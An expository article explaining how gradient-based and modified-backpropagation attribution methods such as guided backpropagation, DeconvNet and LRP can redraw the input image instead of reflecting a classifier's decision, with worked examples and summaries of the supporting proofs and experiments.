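# When attribution methods reconstruct the input instead of revealing the model's computation

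## What attribution methods compute and how they can echo the input

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its contribution to a model's output. The parts may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the steps in an agent's history. For images, the scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a picture in which the bright pixels are the ones that supposedly mattered. Engineers use these maps to look for mistakes in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a scan led to a diagnosis. But some methods produce maps that largely redraw the input and would look much the same if the model had learned something else or nothing at all. This failure is called input reconstruction, and it is hard to spot by eye.

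In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) made attribution maps for a photograph of a tabby cat using guided backpropagation, a method popular for its clean outlines. The network was VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. The map for the highest-scoring class was a sharp drawing of the cat, which most viewers would take as the reason for the label. But the maps for other classes, picked at random, were almost the same. A VGG-16 with random weights, which cannot recognise anything, also produced a map that showed the cat. That map kept every fine detail of the photograph, while the trained network's map kept only some patches. Training therefore changed the map, but apparently not in a way that reflected the network's decision.

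### From pixels to a logit and back

An image classifier of this kind is a long alternation of two simple steps. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a network with three layers computes

f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Here x is the list of pixel values, and the W's (weights) and b's (biases) are numbers fixed by training. The function φ(z) = max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU unit is "on" when z is positive, and then it outputs z; otherwise it outputs zero. In a convolutional network, the early layers apply the same small filters to every patch of the image, and max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

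The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Attribution methods mostly explain the logit, since a class's probability can go up merely because the scores of other classes go down. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for a related technique.

The backward pass starts with a 1 at the chosen logit and a 0 at every other, and works down the layers to the input. It multiplies the signal by the weights at each linear layer, and at each ReLU by 1 if the unit was on and 0 if it was off. The number that reaches a pixel is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel changes slightly.

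As an example, a network has two inputs, one hidden unit h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), and an output S = 3h. For the input (2, 1), h = ReLU(3) = 3 and S = 9. In the backward pass, a signal of 3 reaches h and passes through because the ReLU's input was positive. Multiplying it by each input's weight gives 3 × 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × (−1) = −3 for x₂.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a learned list of numbers called its embedding. A word can't be changed by a small amount, so gradient methods differentiate with respect to the embedding. This gives a list of numbers for each token, which the methods then reduce to one score. One common choice is the length of the gradient vector, which has no sign. Another is to multiply the gradient by the embedding entry by entry and add up the products, which keeps a sign but makes the score depend directly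 on the input's own values.

### The formulas

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the gradient as a saliency map for deep image classifiers. They took the absolute value |∂S/∂xᵢ| and, for colour images, the largest value over the three channels. The gradient can be zero even for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond x = 1, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and x receives no attribution.

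Their remedy was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline represents an absent input and is typically a black image or an all-zero embedding. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, is a related method that takes less compute because it uses only the gradient at the input. Its inventors first proposed it to make maps sharper, according to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017).

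Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit's value, calls it relevance, and shares it out backwards. Write zⱼᵢ for the weight between unit i and the unit j above it, times i's activation. The basic rule, the ε-rule, is

rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ / (Σₖ zⱼₖ + bⱼ ± ε) ] · rⱼ

where ε is a tiny number, added with the sign of the sum before it, that prevents division by zero. In the small network above, the hidden unit holds relevance 9 and receives contributions of 4 and −1, which sum to 3. So x₁ gets 4/3 of 9, or 12, and x₂ gets −3. Gradient times input gives the same two numbers, and this is no accident. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods coincide, up to ε, whenever ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity. LRP has other rules too, some of which favour positive contributions, and the equivalence does not extend to them.

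*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced DeconvNet to show what pattern in an image had activated a given unit. The method sends the unit's activation back down through the filters. At max-pooling layers, it puts each value back where the maximum had been in that image, and Zeiler and Fergus noted that the result therefore "resembles a small piece of the original input image". Reconstruction was the stated aim, but the picture is misleading when people read it as the grounds for a classification.

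Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, then combined DeconvNet with the ordinary gradient to make guided backpropagation. The three methods differ in what they do at a ReLU. The gradient checks whether the unit was on during the forward pass. DeconvNet ignores that and checks whether the signal coming back is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both. Suppose a signal of 3 or −3 comes back to a unit that had received 2 or −2:

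| Forward input to the ReLU | Signal coming back | Gradient passes | DeconvNet passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues describe DeconvNet as passing signals only through units that were on, which fits guided backpropagation but not DeconvNet's own rule. Springenberg and colleagues designed guided backpropagation to block signals from units that lower the score under study, and they stated that the result is not a true gradient. Blocking these signals removes evidence against a class, which is much of what distinguishes one class from another.

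Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of coarse feature maps Aᵏ, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions of each map to get a weight αₖ, and computes

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For VGG-16, the Grad-CAM heatmap is a coarse 14 × 14 grid, which software stretches to the size of the image. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the stretched heatmap by a guided backpropagation map and call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

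Ablation removes part i of the input and records the change S(x) − S(x without part i), so it needs no backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and measured how the probability of the correct class changed.

The next table shows the results of the pixel-level methods on the small network at the input (2, 1). It also includes a second output, T = −3h, and the same hidden unit counts as evidence against T.

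| Method | Scores of x₁ and x₂ for S | Scores of x₁ and x₂ for T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6, −3 | −6, 3 |
| Gradient times input | 12, −3 | −12, 3 |
| Integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 12, −3 | −12, 3 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 12, −3 | −12, 3 |
| DeconvNet | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Ablation (part set to zero) | 9, −3 | −9, 3 |

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation produce a blank map for T because they discard the negative signal at the hidden unit. In a real network, some positive signals remain for almost every class, so the map is not blank. Nie and colleagues prove that in a wide random network, the signals that remain after guided backpropagation add up to the image itself.

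Ablation gives x₁ a score of 9 and integrated gradients gives it 12, and neither score is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example with the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while a method from game theory, which averages over the orders in which features can be added, splits the credit evenly. They call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. Two methods may disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement alone doesn't show that either one is reconstructing the input.

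### Three faults and an innocent case

The literature often runs together three complaints about saliency maps.

One complaint about attribution methods is that their scores do not depend on the model's weights. If scrambling the learned weights leaves the attribution map unchanged, the map cannot help anyone find a bug in the model. However, some changes to the weights do not affect the model's behaviour, such as swapping two hidden units together with their connections, and Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to stay the same in such cases. The complaint therefore applies only to scores that stay the same when the function itself changes.

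Another complaint is that the scores do not depend on which output is explained. This can happen even when a method depends heavily on the model's weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes Eigen-CAM, which combines a network's feature maps according to their main direction of variation and uses no gradient from any class. Its map changes if the network is retrained, but for a given network and image it is the same for every class. Conversely, a score could change with the predicted label without using the model, for example by counting the letters each word shares with the label's name.

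Maps for different classes can legitimately overlap, since "tabby" and "tiger cat" may both depend on the same stripes. But Nie and colleagues picked their comparison classes at random, so shared features are a weak explanation for the overlap they found. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map was for. They took images containing two kinds of object, drew a map for one of them, and asked 43 online workers which one it showed. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which is no better than chance, 53% with DeconvNet, and still only 61% with Guided Grad-CAM.

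The remaining criticism is that when a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the product can still look like the input even if the gradient changes completely. Consider an image of six pixels, two black and four bright: (0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3). Suppose one model has the gradient (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1) and another has (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1). The products are (0, 0, 3, 3, −3, −3) and (0, 0, 3, −3, 3, −3). If the map shows only the absolute value of each score, as many do, both models produce the same image of four bright pixels and two black ones. Both gradients have absolute value 1 at every pixel, so all the structure in that image comes from the input.

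There is still a reasonable case for multiplying the gradient by the input. Ancona and colleagues consider a model that predicts capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient ranks the second investment far higher. But if someone puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second 100, which are the values the product gives. Likewise, a black pixel contributes nothing compared with a black baseline. So the product can correctly measure contribution and still be a poor guide to what the model has learned. Ancona and colleagues concede that nobody had established how much of the sharpness of such maps comes from the image itself.

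Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, spell out the extreme case: for a linear model with random weights, integrated gradients returns a noisy copy of the image. (Their formula carries a stray factor of one half, which completeness rules out, but the argument survives.)

An attribution map that shows edges can be correct, because some models really do rely on edges. Suppose a model scans a row of pixels and adds up the upward jumps in brightness, S = Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ). For the row (0, 0, 5, 5), the gradient is (0, −1, 1, 0), which correctly marks only the edge. If the model instead sums the brightness of the row, the gradient becomes (1, 1, 1, 1) and the map no longer shows the edge. An edge detector, which does not use the model, would mark the same edge in both cases. A single map therefore cannot show whether the model relies on edges or the method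 merely copied them from the input. To tell these apart, one must change the model or the output while holding the input fixed.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Such comparisons need a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can decide the result. Spearman correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two rankings. For the two six-pixel products above, it is 0 if the scores keep their signs and 1 if only their absolute values are used. Adebayo and colleagues report both versions, which differ in the same way for gradient times input when they randomise a network. The survey by Sarpong and Commey lists that method only as a "pass" on the same test, which omits this difference. Neither version accounts for where pixels lie, so shuffling both maps in the same way leaves the correlation unchanged. Ranking also discards the size of the differences between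 scores.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) does respect position. It compares the maps window by window, using the mean scores m and m′ in the two windows, their variances v and v′, and their covariance k:

SSIM = (2mm′ + C₁)(2k + C₂) / [(m² + m′² + C₁)(v + v′ + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants, and the final score is the average over all windows. Two blank windows score 1, the maximum, so two mostly empty maps can score high even if the rest of their contents differ. The score also depends on how the maps were scaled. Adebayo and colleagues scale theirs to between −1 and 1.

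HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) similarity compares the outlines in two maps. The gradients here are changes in brightness across the picture, not derivatives of the model. The method divides each map into cells, tallies the directions of the brightness changes in each cell, and correlates the two sets of tallies. It discards exact positions within a cell and, usually, which side of an edge is brighter. Two maps that trace the same contours will therefore score high even if they differ in which contours are marked as evidence for the class and which as evidence against it.

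Cosine similarity treats each map as a long vector and measures the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It ignores overall scale, and a few very large scores can dominate it. For the six-pixel products, it is 0 when the signs are kept and 1 when they are dropped. If neither map has negative scores, the cosine cannot fall below zero and is seldom close to it. Two maps filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, so a value of 0.8 between two such maps would indicate almost no resemblance.

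High similarity after a drastic change to the model is a warning sign, once blank areas and positive-only scores are ruled out as the cause. Low similarity proves much less. Nie and colleagues averaged the straight-line distance between the maps for two random classes over 10,000 images, and found it far larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They conclude that the gradient is class-sensitive. It probably is, but gradient maps are also very noisy, and maps of pure random noise would also be far apart on this test.

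### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. The cat drawing is highly plausible but nearly worthless as an explanation of why the network preferred one class to another. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this gap early. They called guided backpropagation "more aesthetically pleasing" than DeconvNet, but workers could tell the classes apart better with DeconvNet.

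Parts of an input that stand out to people are especially likely to mislead them about what a model uses. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork. But when they covered parts of the image, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Most viewers would have accepted an image of the lettering as an explanation of the classification.

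A plausible map can also be faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, where a person would also look. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement fits what the map suggested, that the network had been using gender, but it isn't conclusive because balancing the data might have helped regardless of what the map showed.

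People's trust in a map is poor evidence that it is faithful to the network. In another of their experiments, workers saw maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.00 with guided backpropagation and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. So guided backpropagation maps carry some information about the network. But the two networks differ in both architecture and weights, and the ratings don't show which difference the workers were responding to.

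To measure faithfulness more directly, Selvaraju and colleagues correlated each method's map with an ablation map over 2,510 images. The rank correlations were all low: 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. But ablation maps are themselves an imperfect reference. Ancona and colleagues show that they change with the size of the covered patch, and pick out the main subject only when the patches are large. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a score may drop because the network never saw anything like a half-covered image in training. They found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a flaw in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

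## Proof that guided backpropagation redraws the image

Mathematical analysis can show some things about guided backpropagation that ablation shows poorly. Nie and colleagues calculated what the method's map will look like if a network's weights are random numbers from a known distribution. A random network has learned nothing, so a recognisable picture in its map has to come from the image and the method.

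### The map as a sum of filters

The network in the main proof has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Nie and colleagues call it a three-layer network because they count the input. The convolutional layer compares N filters with each of J overlapping patches of the image. A patch 3 pixels wide and 3 high, in three colours, is a list of p = 27 numbers, and so is each filter. Filter i responds to patch j with the dot product wᵢ·yⱼ. The unit is on if this is positive, which means that the filter and the patch point less than 90° apart. The logit of class k is

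Sₖ = Σⱼ Σᵢ Vᵢⱼₖ · ReLU(wᵢ·yⱼ)

where the top weight Vᵢⱼₖ connects filter i at patch j to class k.

Lemma 1 puts three methods into a single formula:

mapₖ = (1/Z) Σⱼ Pⱼ Σᵢ h(Vᵢⱼₖ) · w̃ᵢⱼ

Pⱼ puts a patch-sized result back in its place in the image, and Z sets the overall scale. The methods differ in the other two terms:

| Method | h(V) | w̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | V | the filter if it is on, otherwise zero |
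| Guided backpropagation | V if positive, otherwise zero | the filter if it is on, otherwise zero |
| DeconvNet | V if positive, otherwise zero | the filter, whether on or off |

Every map is therefore a sum of filters placed across the image, and the pixel values do not appear in the sum. The image affects the gradient and guided backpropagation only by determining which filters are on, and in this small network it does not affect DeconvNet at all. So it is surprising that adding up filters can reproduce the image.

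### Why the active filters point along the patch

A patch of two numbers, say (3, 4), can be drawn as an arrow at an angle of 53.1°. Suppose eight filters of length 1 are spaced evenly around the circle, at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. The active filters, those within 90° of the patch, are at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. They add up to (1, 2.41), an arrow at 67.5°. With 16 filters, the active ones run from −22.5° to 135° and their sum points at 56.25°, only 3.1° away from the patch.

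The error shrinks as the filters get denser because the active ones fill a half-circle centred on the patch. Each filter on one side of the patch has a counterpart about equally far on the other side, so their components perpendicular to the patch cancel and their components along it add up.

Random filters in p dimensions do the same on average. In Theorem 1, every weight in both layers is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation c, so a filter is equally likely to point in any direction. The proof, in the paper's Appendix B, rotates the axes until one of them lies along the patch. Whether a filter is on depends only on its coordinate along that axis. The other p − 1 coordinates are positive as often as negative, so they average to zero. The coordinate along the patch averages c/√(2π), or about 0.4c, when the filters that are off count as zero. Hence

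E[w̃] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The average is a copy of the patch, rescaled to a fixed length.

### How the class drops out

Now give the 16 filters top weights for two classes. For class A the weights alternate around the circle between +1 and −1, and for class B every sign is the opposite. The two methods return arrows in these directions:

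| Class explained | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| A | −33.75° | 45° |
| B | 146.25° | 67.5° |

The two gradients point in opposite directions and lie almost at right angles to the patch, so they lose the patch's direction. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative top weights, which leaves four active filters for each class. Each set is still spread over the half-circle around the patch, so both sums point roughly in the patch's direction.

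In the random network, the class enters the formula only through the top weights. Once guided backpropagation has set the negative ones to zero, the average top weight is c/√(2π), whichever class one explains. As N grows, the part of the sum that lies along the patch grows in proportion to N, while the random differences between classes grow only in proportion to √N. With enough filters, the map approaches the same picture for every class, which Nie and colleagues write as

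mapₖ(x) ≈ x

A positive top weight means that a filter supports the class. But when the signs of the top weights are unrelated to what the filters detect, the supporting filters are a random sample of all the active ones, and a random sample points along the patch whatever the class. Many descriptions of the method suggest instead that the result depends on the class. *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), for example, describes removing negative gradients as a way to pass on only "positive, class-relevant features".

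The gradient keeps the signs of the top weights, which average to zero, so the contributions along the patch cancel. By Theorem 2, the gradient map of the random network approaches Gaussian noise. DeconvNet's map does too, because although DeconvNet drops the negative top weights, it adds up filters from the whole circle, including those that are off. In the example with alternating signs, the eight filters with positive weights are evenly spaced around the circle and add up to exactly zero.

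The noise in the gradient map is accurate, because the logits of a random network depend on the pixels in a random way.

### What "approximately x" leaves out

The formula for the average divides each patch y by its length ‖y‖. To recover the image from this formula, Appendix B assumes that all patches have the same length, which is not true of photographs. Without this assumption, the map at each pixel is the pixel's value times the sum of 1/‖y‖ over all patches that contain it.

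Take a row of eight pixels, (1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 10, 10, 10), and patches two pixels wide. Leaving out the two end pixels, which fewer patches cover, the map is proportional to

(1.41, 1.41, 0.81, 1.70, 1.41, 1.41)

The dim half and the bright half come out the same, and only the step between them is visible. According to the theorem, then, guided backpropagation returns the image with its local contrast evened out, so faint texture in a shadow appears as strongly as bold texture in full light. Many networks take in pixel values with the average subtracted, which makes dark areas negative and light areas positive. The map keeps the sign of these values but not their size. Evening out the contrast makes the map look more like a drawing than a copy, even though random filters have no preference for edges.

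Length can also be lost in one-bit compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that measures a signal x against many random vectors, the rows of a matrix A, and keeps only the sign of each result. *One-bit compressed sensing with partial Gaussian circulant matrices* (2017) notes that when the threshold is zero, one can hope to recover only the signal's direction. One way to estimate that direction starts from A\*sign(Ax), which adds the random vectors with positive results and subtracts those with negative ones. Guided backpropagation adds the filters that are on and ignores the rest, which on average gives the same direction at half the length. So for a random network, guided backpropagation is close to a standard method for recovering a signal, applied to each patch.

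Leon Sixt pointed out an error in the proof of Theorem 1, according to the paper's acknowledgements, which don't describe it. The corrected appendix still contains a slip. It keeps the part of an inactive filter that is perpendicular to the patch, although by Lemma 1 such a filter contributes nothing. These parts average to zero, so Theorem 1 still holds. In Theorem 2 they produce a small term with information about the image "buried" in the noise. Correcting the slip removes that term and gives the gradient's noise the same distribution for every image, so the theorem's conclusion holds more cleanly than in the original.

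### Small filters, pooling and depth

How many filters the average needs depends on the size of the patch. For a single patch, the cosine similarity between the patch and the sum of filters is roughly

1/√(1 + π²p/N)

so N has to grow in proportion to p. For patches of 27 numbers, 1,000 filters give a cosine of about 0.89. In a convolutional layer that moves one pixel at a time, nine such patches overlap at each pixel and their errors partly cancel, which raises the figure to about 0.99.

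In a fully connected network, each hidden unit takes the whole image as input, so the whole image is a single patch. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, p is 150,528. With 4,096 hidden units, the estimated cosine is about 0.05. Nie and colleagues tried a random fully connected network of this size, and guided backpropagation returned only noise. With a random convolutional network of 256 filters, each 7 × 7 pixels, it returned a recognisable cat. They then shrank the image to 64 × 64 for the fully connected network and raised the number of hidden units to 70,000. The result still looked worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

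This supports the claim that small filters matter, though the last comparison is less clear than it looks. By the rough estimate, both maps should match their images about equally well, with a cosine near 0.6. The maps were compared by eye, and the fully connected network's picture was smaller and coarser, which may explain part of the difference.

DeconvNet recovers the image only with max-pooling, which makes it send each signal back to the place where a filter responded most strongly. In a random network, half of all responses are negative, but the strongest of four neighbouring responses is negative only if all four are. If they were independent, that would happen one time in 16. Most of the filters that get a signal therefore responded positively, so their sum is biased towards the patch. When Nie and colleagues added a max-pooling layer to the random convolutional network, DeconvNet's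 map changed from noise to a recognisable image, while the other two methods' maps changed little.

Deep networks are harder to treat because the signal coming back from the upper layers takes the place of the top weights. Nie and colleagues argue in Proposition 1 that if the layers are wide and random, this signal consists of roughly independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, so Theorem 1 applies to the bottom layer as before. The random VGG-16 experiment is consistent with this: DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both redrew the image, while the gradient was noise.

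*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) points out that the independence assumption fails if guided backpropagation in one layer gives a signal that points along that layer's input, because the signal that reaches the layer below is then already related to that layer's activations. For one hidden layer whose weight vectors are of equal length and at right angles to each other, the paper instead proves that a signal aligned with the activations gives a map at least as close to the image as a signal of independent random numbers does.

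On this account, extra layers improve the recovery of the image. To test this on VGG-16, Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient rule with guided backpropagation's rule one layer at a time, starting from the top. The cosine similarity between the map and the image tended to rise with each replacement, for both random and trained weights.

The result also holds for non-Gaussian weights if they have mean zero and all directions are equally likely. In VGG-16, weights drawn from a ring-shaped distribution, which meets this condition, recovered the image about as well as Gaussian ones. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favour some directions over others, did significantly worse and distorted the colours.

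### From random to trained weights

The proof assumes that the top weights are independent of the filters, but training makes them dependent. Suppose training has given class A positive weights on the active filters from −22.5° to 45°, and class B positive weights on those from 67.5° to 135°. Guided backpropagation then returns an arrow at 11.25° for A and one at 101.25° for B. This 90° difference reflects what the two classes depend on, and it is consistent with Theorem 1. A random network also has no decision worth explaining, so a method could in principle redraw the image for a random network and still explain a trained one well.

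Nie and colleagues extend the argument to trained networks in two steps, neither of which is a proof. One step concerns which parts of the image are recovered. Trained filters no longer point in all directions. Those in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so a patch without edges falls into a "dead zone" where the filters are inactive, and later layers block more patches. The recovery is therefore partial, as in the trained VGG-16's map of the cat.

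The other step is to show that the picture does not depend on the class. They compared the weights that lead into different neurons of VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found that the histograms were almost the same. From this they infer that guided backpropagation would give nearly the same picture for every neuron in that layer. Any positive mixture of these pictures would then be that picture again, whatever the class. The inference is weak because shuffling a neuron's weights leaves the histogram unchanged but changes which patterns activate the neuron and where. The case for trained networks therefore depends on experiments. Sarpong and Commey's survey likewise lists guided backpropagation's insensitivity to a model's weights as an empirical finding, not a theorem.

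In the most informative experiment, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. Each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the image from the map. But once all the convolutional layers were trained, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers, which turn the detected patterns into a choice of class, were trained or random.

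They also randomized one layer at a time in the fully trained network. The map was blurry when the first layer was random. It was clean but showed much of the background when the random layer was in the third of the five convolutional blocks, and clean with no background when it was in the fifth. So guided backpropagation does depend on learned weights, mostly those of the early layers, which all classes share. Such a map could help someone check whether the early filters had trained properly, but it would be of little use for finding out why the network chose one label over another.

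The distances between guided backpropagation maps for two random classes were small, which also suggests that the method redraws the image. DeconvNet's distances were slightly larger in the trained VGG-16, but still small. The distances between gradient maps were large even in a VGG-16 with random weights, as Theorem 2 predicts. That network cannot tell classes apart, so large distances alone do not show that the gradient responds to the class.

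Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found the same insensitivity with another measure in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class on 200 images. The structural similarity was very close to 1 for most methods that modify the backward pass, including guided backpropagation. They attribute guided backpropagation's failure to its extra ReLU, and distinguish this from the convergence to a single direction that they prove for some other methods.

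Nie and colleagues also tried to change the network's decision while leaving the image almost unchanged. They took a photograph of a panda and shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the network's error. VGG-16 then classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed, even though the label and the on-off pattern of many ReLUs inside the network had. This suggests that those two maps depend little on the network's decision. The change in the gradient map is weaker evidence that it does reflect the decision, because gradients can change a lot after any small disturbance, and the test did not include a disturbance of the same size that left the label unchanged.

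The paper also compared guided backpropagation with a simple edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The results looked very similar at first glance, but guided backpropagation left out some of the background. For ResNet-50, a network with connections that skip layers, the guided backpropagation maps were much like those from VGG-16 except for a grid-like texture, which the paper tentatively attributes to the skip connections.

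These results all concern image classifiers, but people also use the method on other kinds of data. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies it to a network that detects a heart rhythm disorder, and computes a score for every point of a recording from the logit of the chosen class. The theorem gives a reason to compare the scores for two different diagnoses on the same recording before treating either set as the reason for a diagnosis, though it does not show that such scores are wrong.

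### Whether the partial image is an explanation

Zheng and colleagues accept that these methods reconstruct the input, but they conclude that the resulting map still shows which information in the input the model used. In their experiments, the map from a trained VGG-16 was less similar to the image than the map from a VGG-16 with random weights. The trained network's map kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it. They consider it a mistake to read the map as a set of importance scores.

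What is missing from the map plausibly reflects something about the network. But training does not always remove information about the input in the same way. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured how well trained probes could recover image patches from the outputs of trained layers and of random ones, and the difference varied from model to model. The study did not test attribution methods, but its results are a reason not to generalise from VGG-16.

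To support their reading, Zheng and colleagues fed guided backpropagation maps back into a classifier as if they were photographs and measured how much the evidence for the chosen class changed. The classifier was a ResNet-18 with 92.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The results formed two clusters, one where the map alone gave about the same evidence as the photograph and one where it did not. The classifier was right more often on images in the first cluster.

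So the maps do contain information that the network can use, but a good drawing of the image would too, even one made without the network. The study compared the maps with photographs from which low-scoring pixels had been removed. Comparing them with the output of an edge detector would have been a harder test.

Zheng and colleagues also use their account to diagnose mistakes. An ImageNet classifier had labelled a picture of a loupe, a small magnifying glass, as a tub. They started the backward pass from the activations of each layer in turn and drew the results. In the later layers, a drain and a human figure dominated the picture, and they conclude that these misled the model. That may be true, but a backward pass that starts from a layer's activations does not involve any logit, so the pictures would have been the same if they had set out to explain "loupe".

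## Proof that passing back only positive relevance loses the decision

Nie and colleagues' proof covers only random networks, but Sixt and colleagues proved a result for some versions of LRP that also applies to trained ones. They showed that if a method passes back only positive relevance, the influence of the chosen class shrinks from layer to layer. In the end, the class can change only the strength of the map or flip its sign, and software usually removes differences in strength when it rescales a map for display.

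### Sharing out relevance by positive contributions

The rule that causes this is the z⁺-rule. As before, zⱼᵢ is the weight between unit i and the unit j above it, times i's activation. The rule is

rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ⁺ / Σₖ zⱼₖ⁺ ] · rⱼ

where z⁺ equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. In the LRP family it goes by the name α₁β₀. Two related methods, Excitation Backprop and deep Taylor decomposition, use it too.

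The hidden unit h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) again has the input (2, 1) and a relevance of 9, with contributions of 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The ε-rule gives 12 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. The z⁺-rule gives all 9 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, although x₂ lowers the output.

Ignoring negative contributions can mislead even in a shallow network, because large contributions sometimes cancel. Suppose S = h₁ + h₂ − h₃, where h₁ = x₁ and both h₂ and h₃ equal 100x₂. Then S = x₁. At the input (1, 1), the positive contributions to S are 1 from h₁ and 100 from h₂, so the z⁺-rule gives x₂ 99% of the relevance, whereas the ε-rule correctly gives it none.

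Rao, Böhle and Schiele built a case like this in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). They started from a VGG-19 whose output for one part of an image had no connection to the other parts, and added two units without changing the network's function. The z⁺-rule then moved nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that could not affect the output.

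In a deep network the rule has a further problem, which comes from repetition. Each unit splits its relevance among the units below it in shares that are never negative and, leaving biases aside, add up to 1. These shares form a column of numbers, and the columns for a whole layer form a matrix Z⁺. The backward pass multiplies the matrices together:

map = Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ ⋯ Zₙ⁺ · v

The vector v holds the chosen logit's value in one entry and zeros everywhere else, so it picks out one column of the product. The class affects the map only through v, so if all the columns point in the same direction, every class gets the same picture.

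### Why the columns become alike

Suppose a network has two classes and two units in every layer, and each layer's matrix has the columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). After one layer, these columns are the maps for classes A and B. In the next layer, 60% of A's relevance is split according to the first column and 40% according to the second, which gives 0.6 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.4 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.48, 0.52). Continuing in this way gives:

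| Layers | Map for class A | Map for class B | Gap between first entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.09 |
| 5 | (0.42996, 0.57004) | (0.42753, 0.57247) | 0.00243 |

After five layers nobody could tell the two maps apart by eye.

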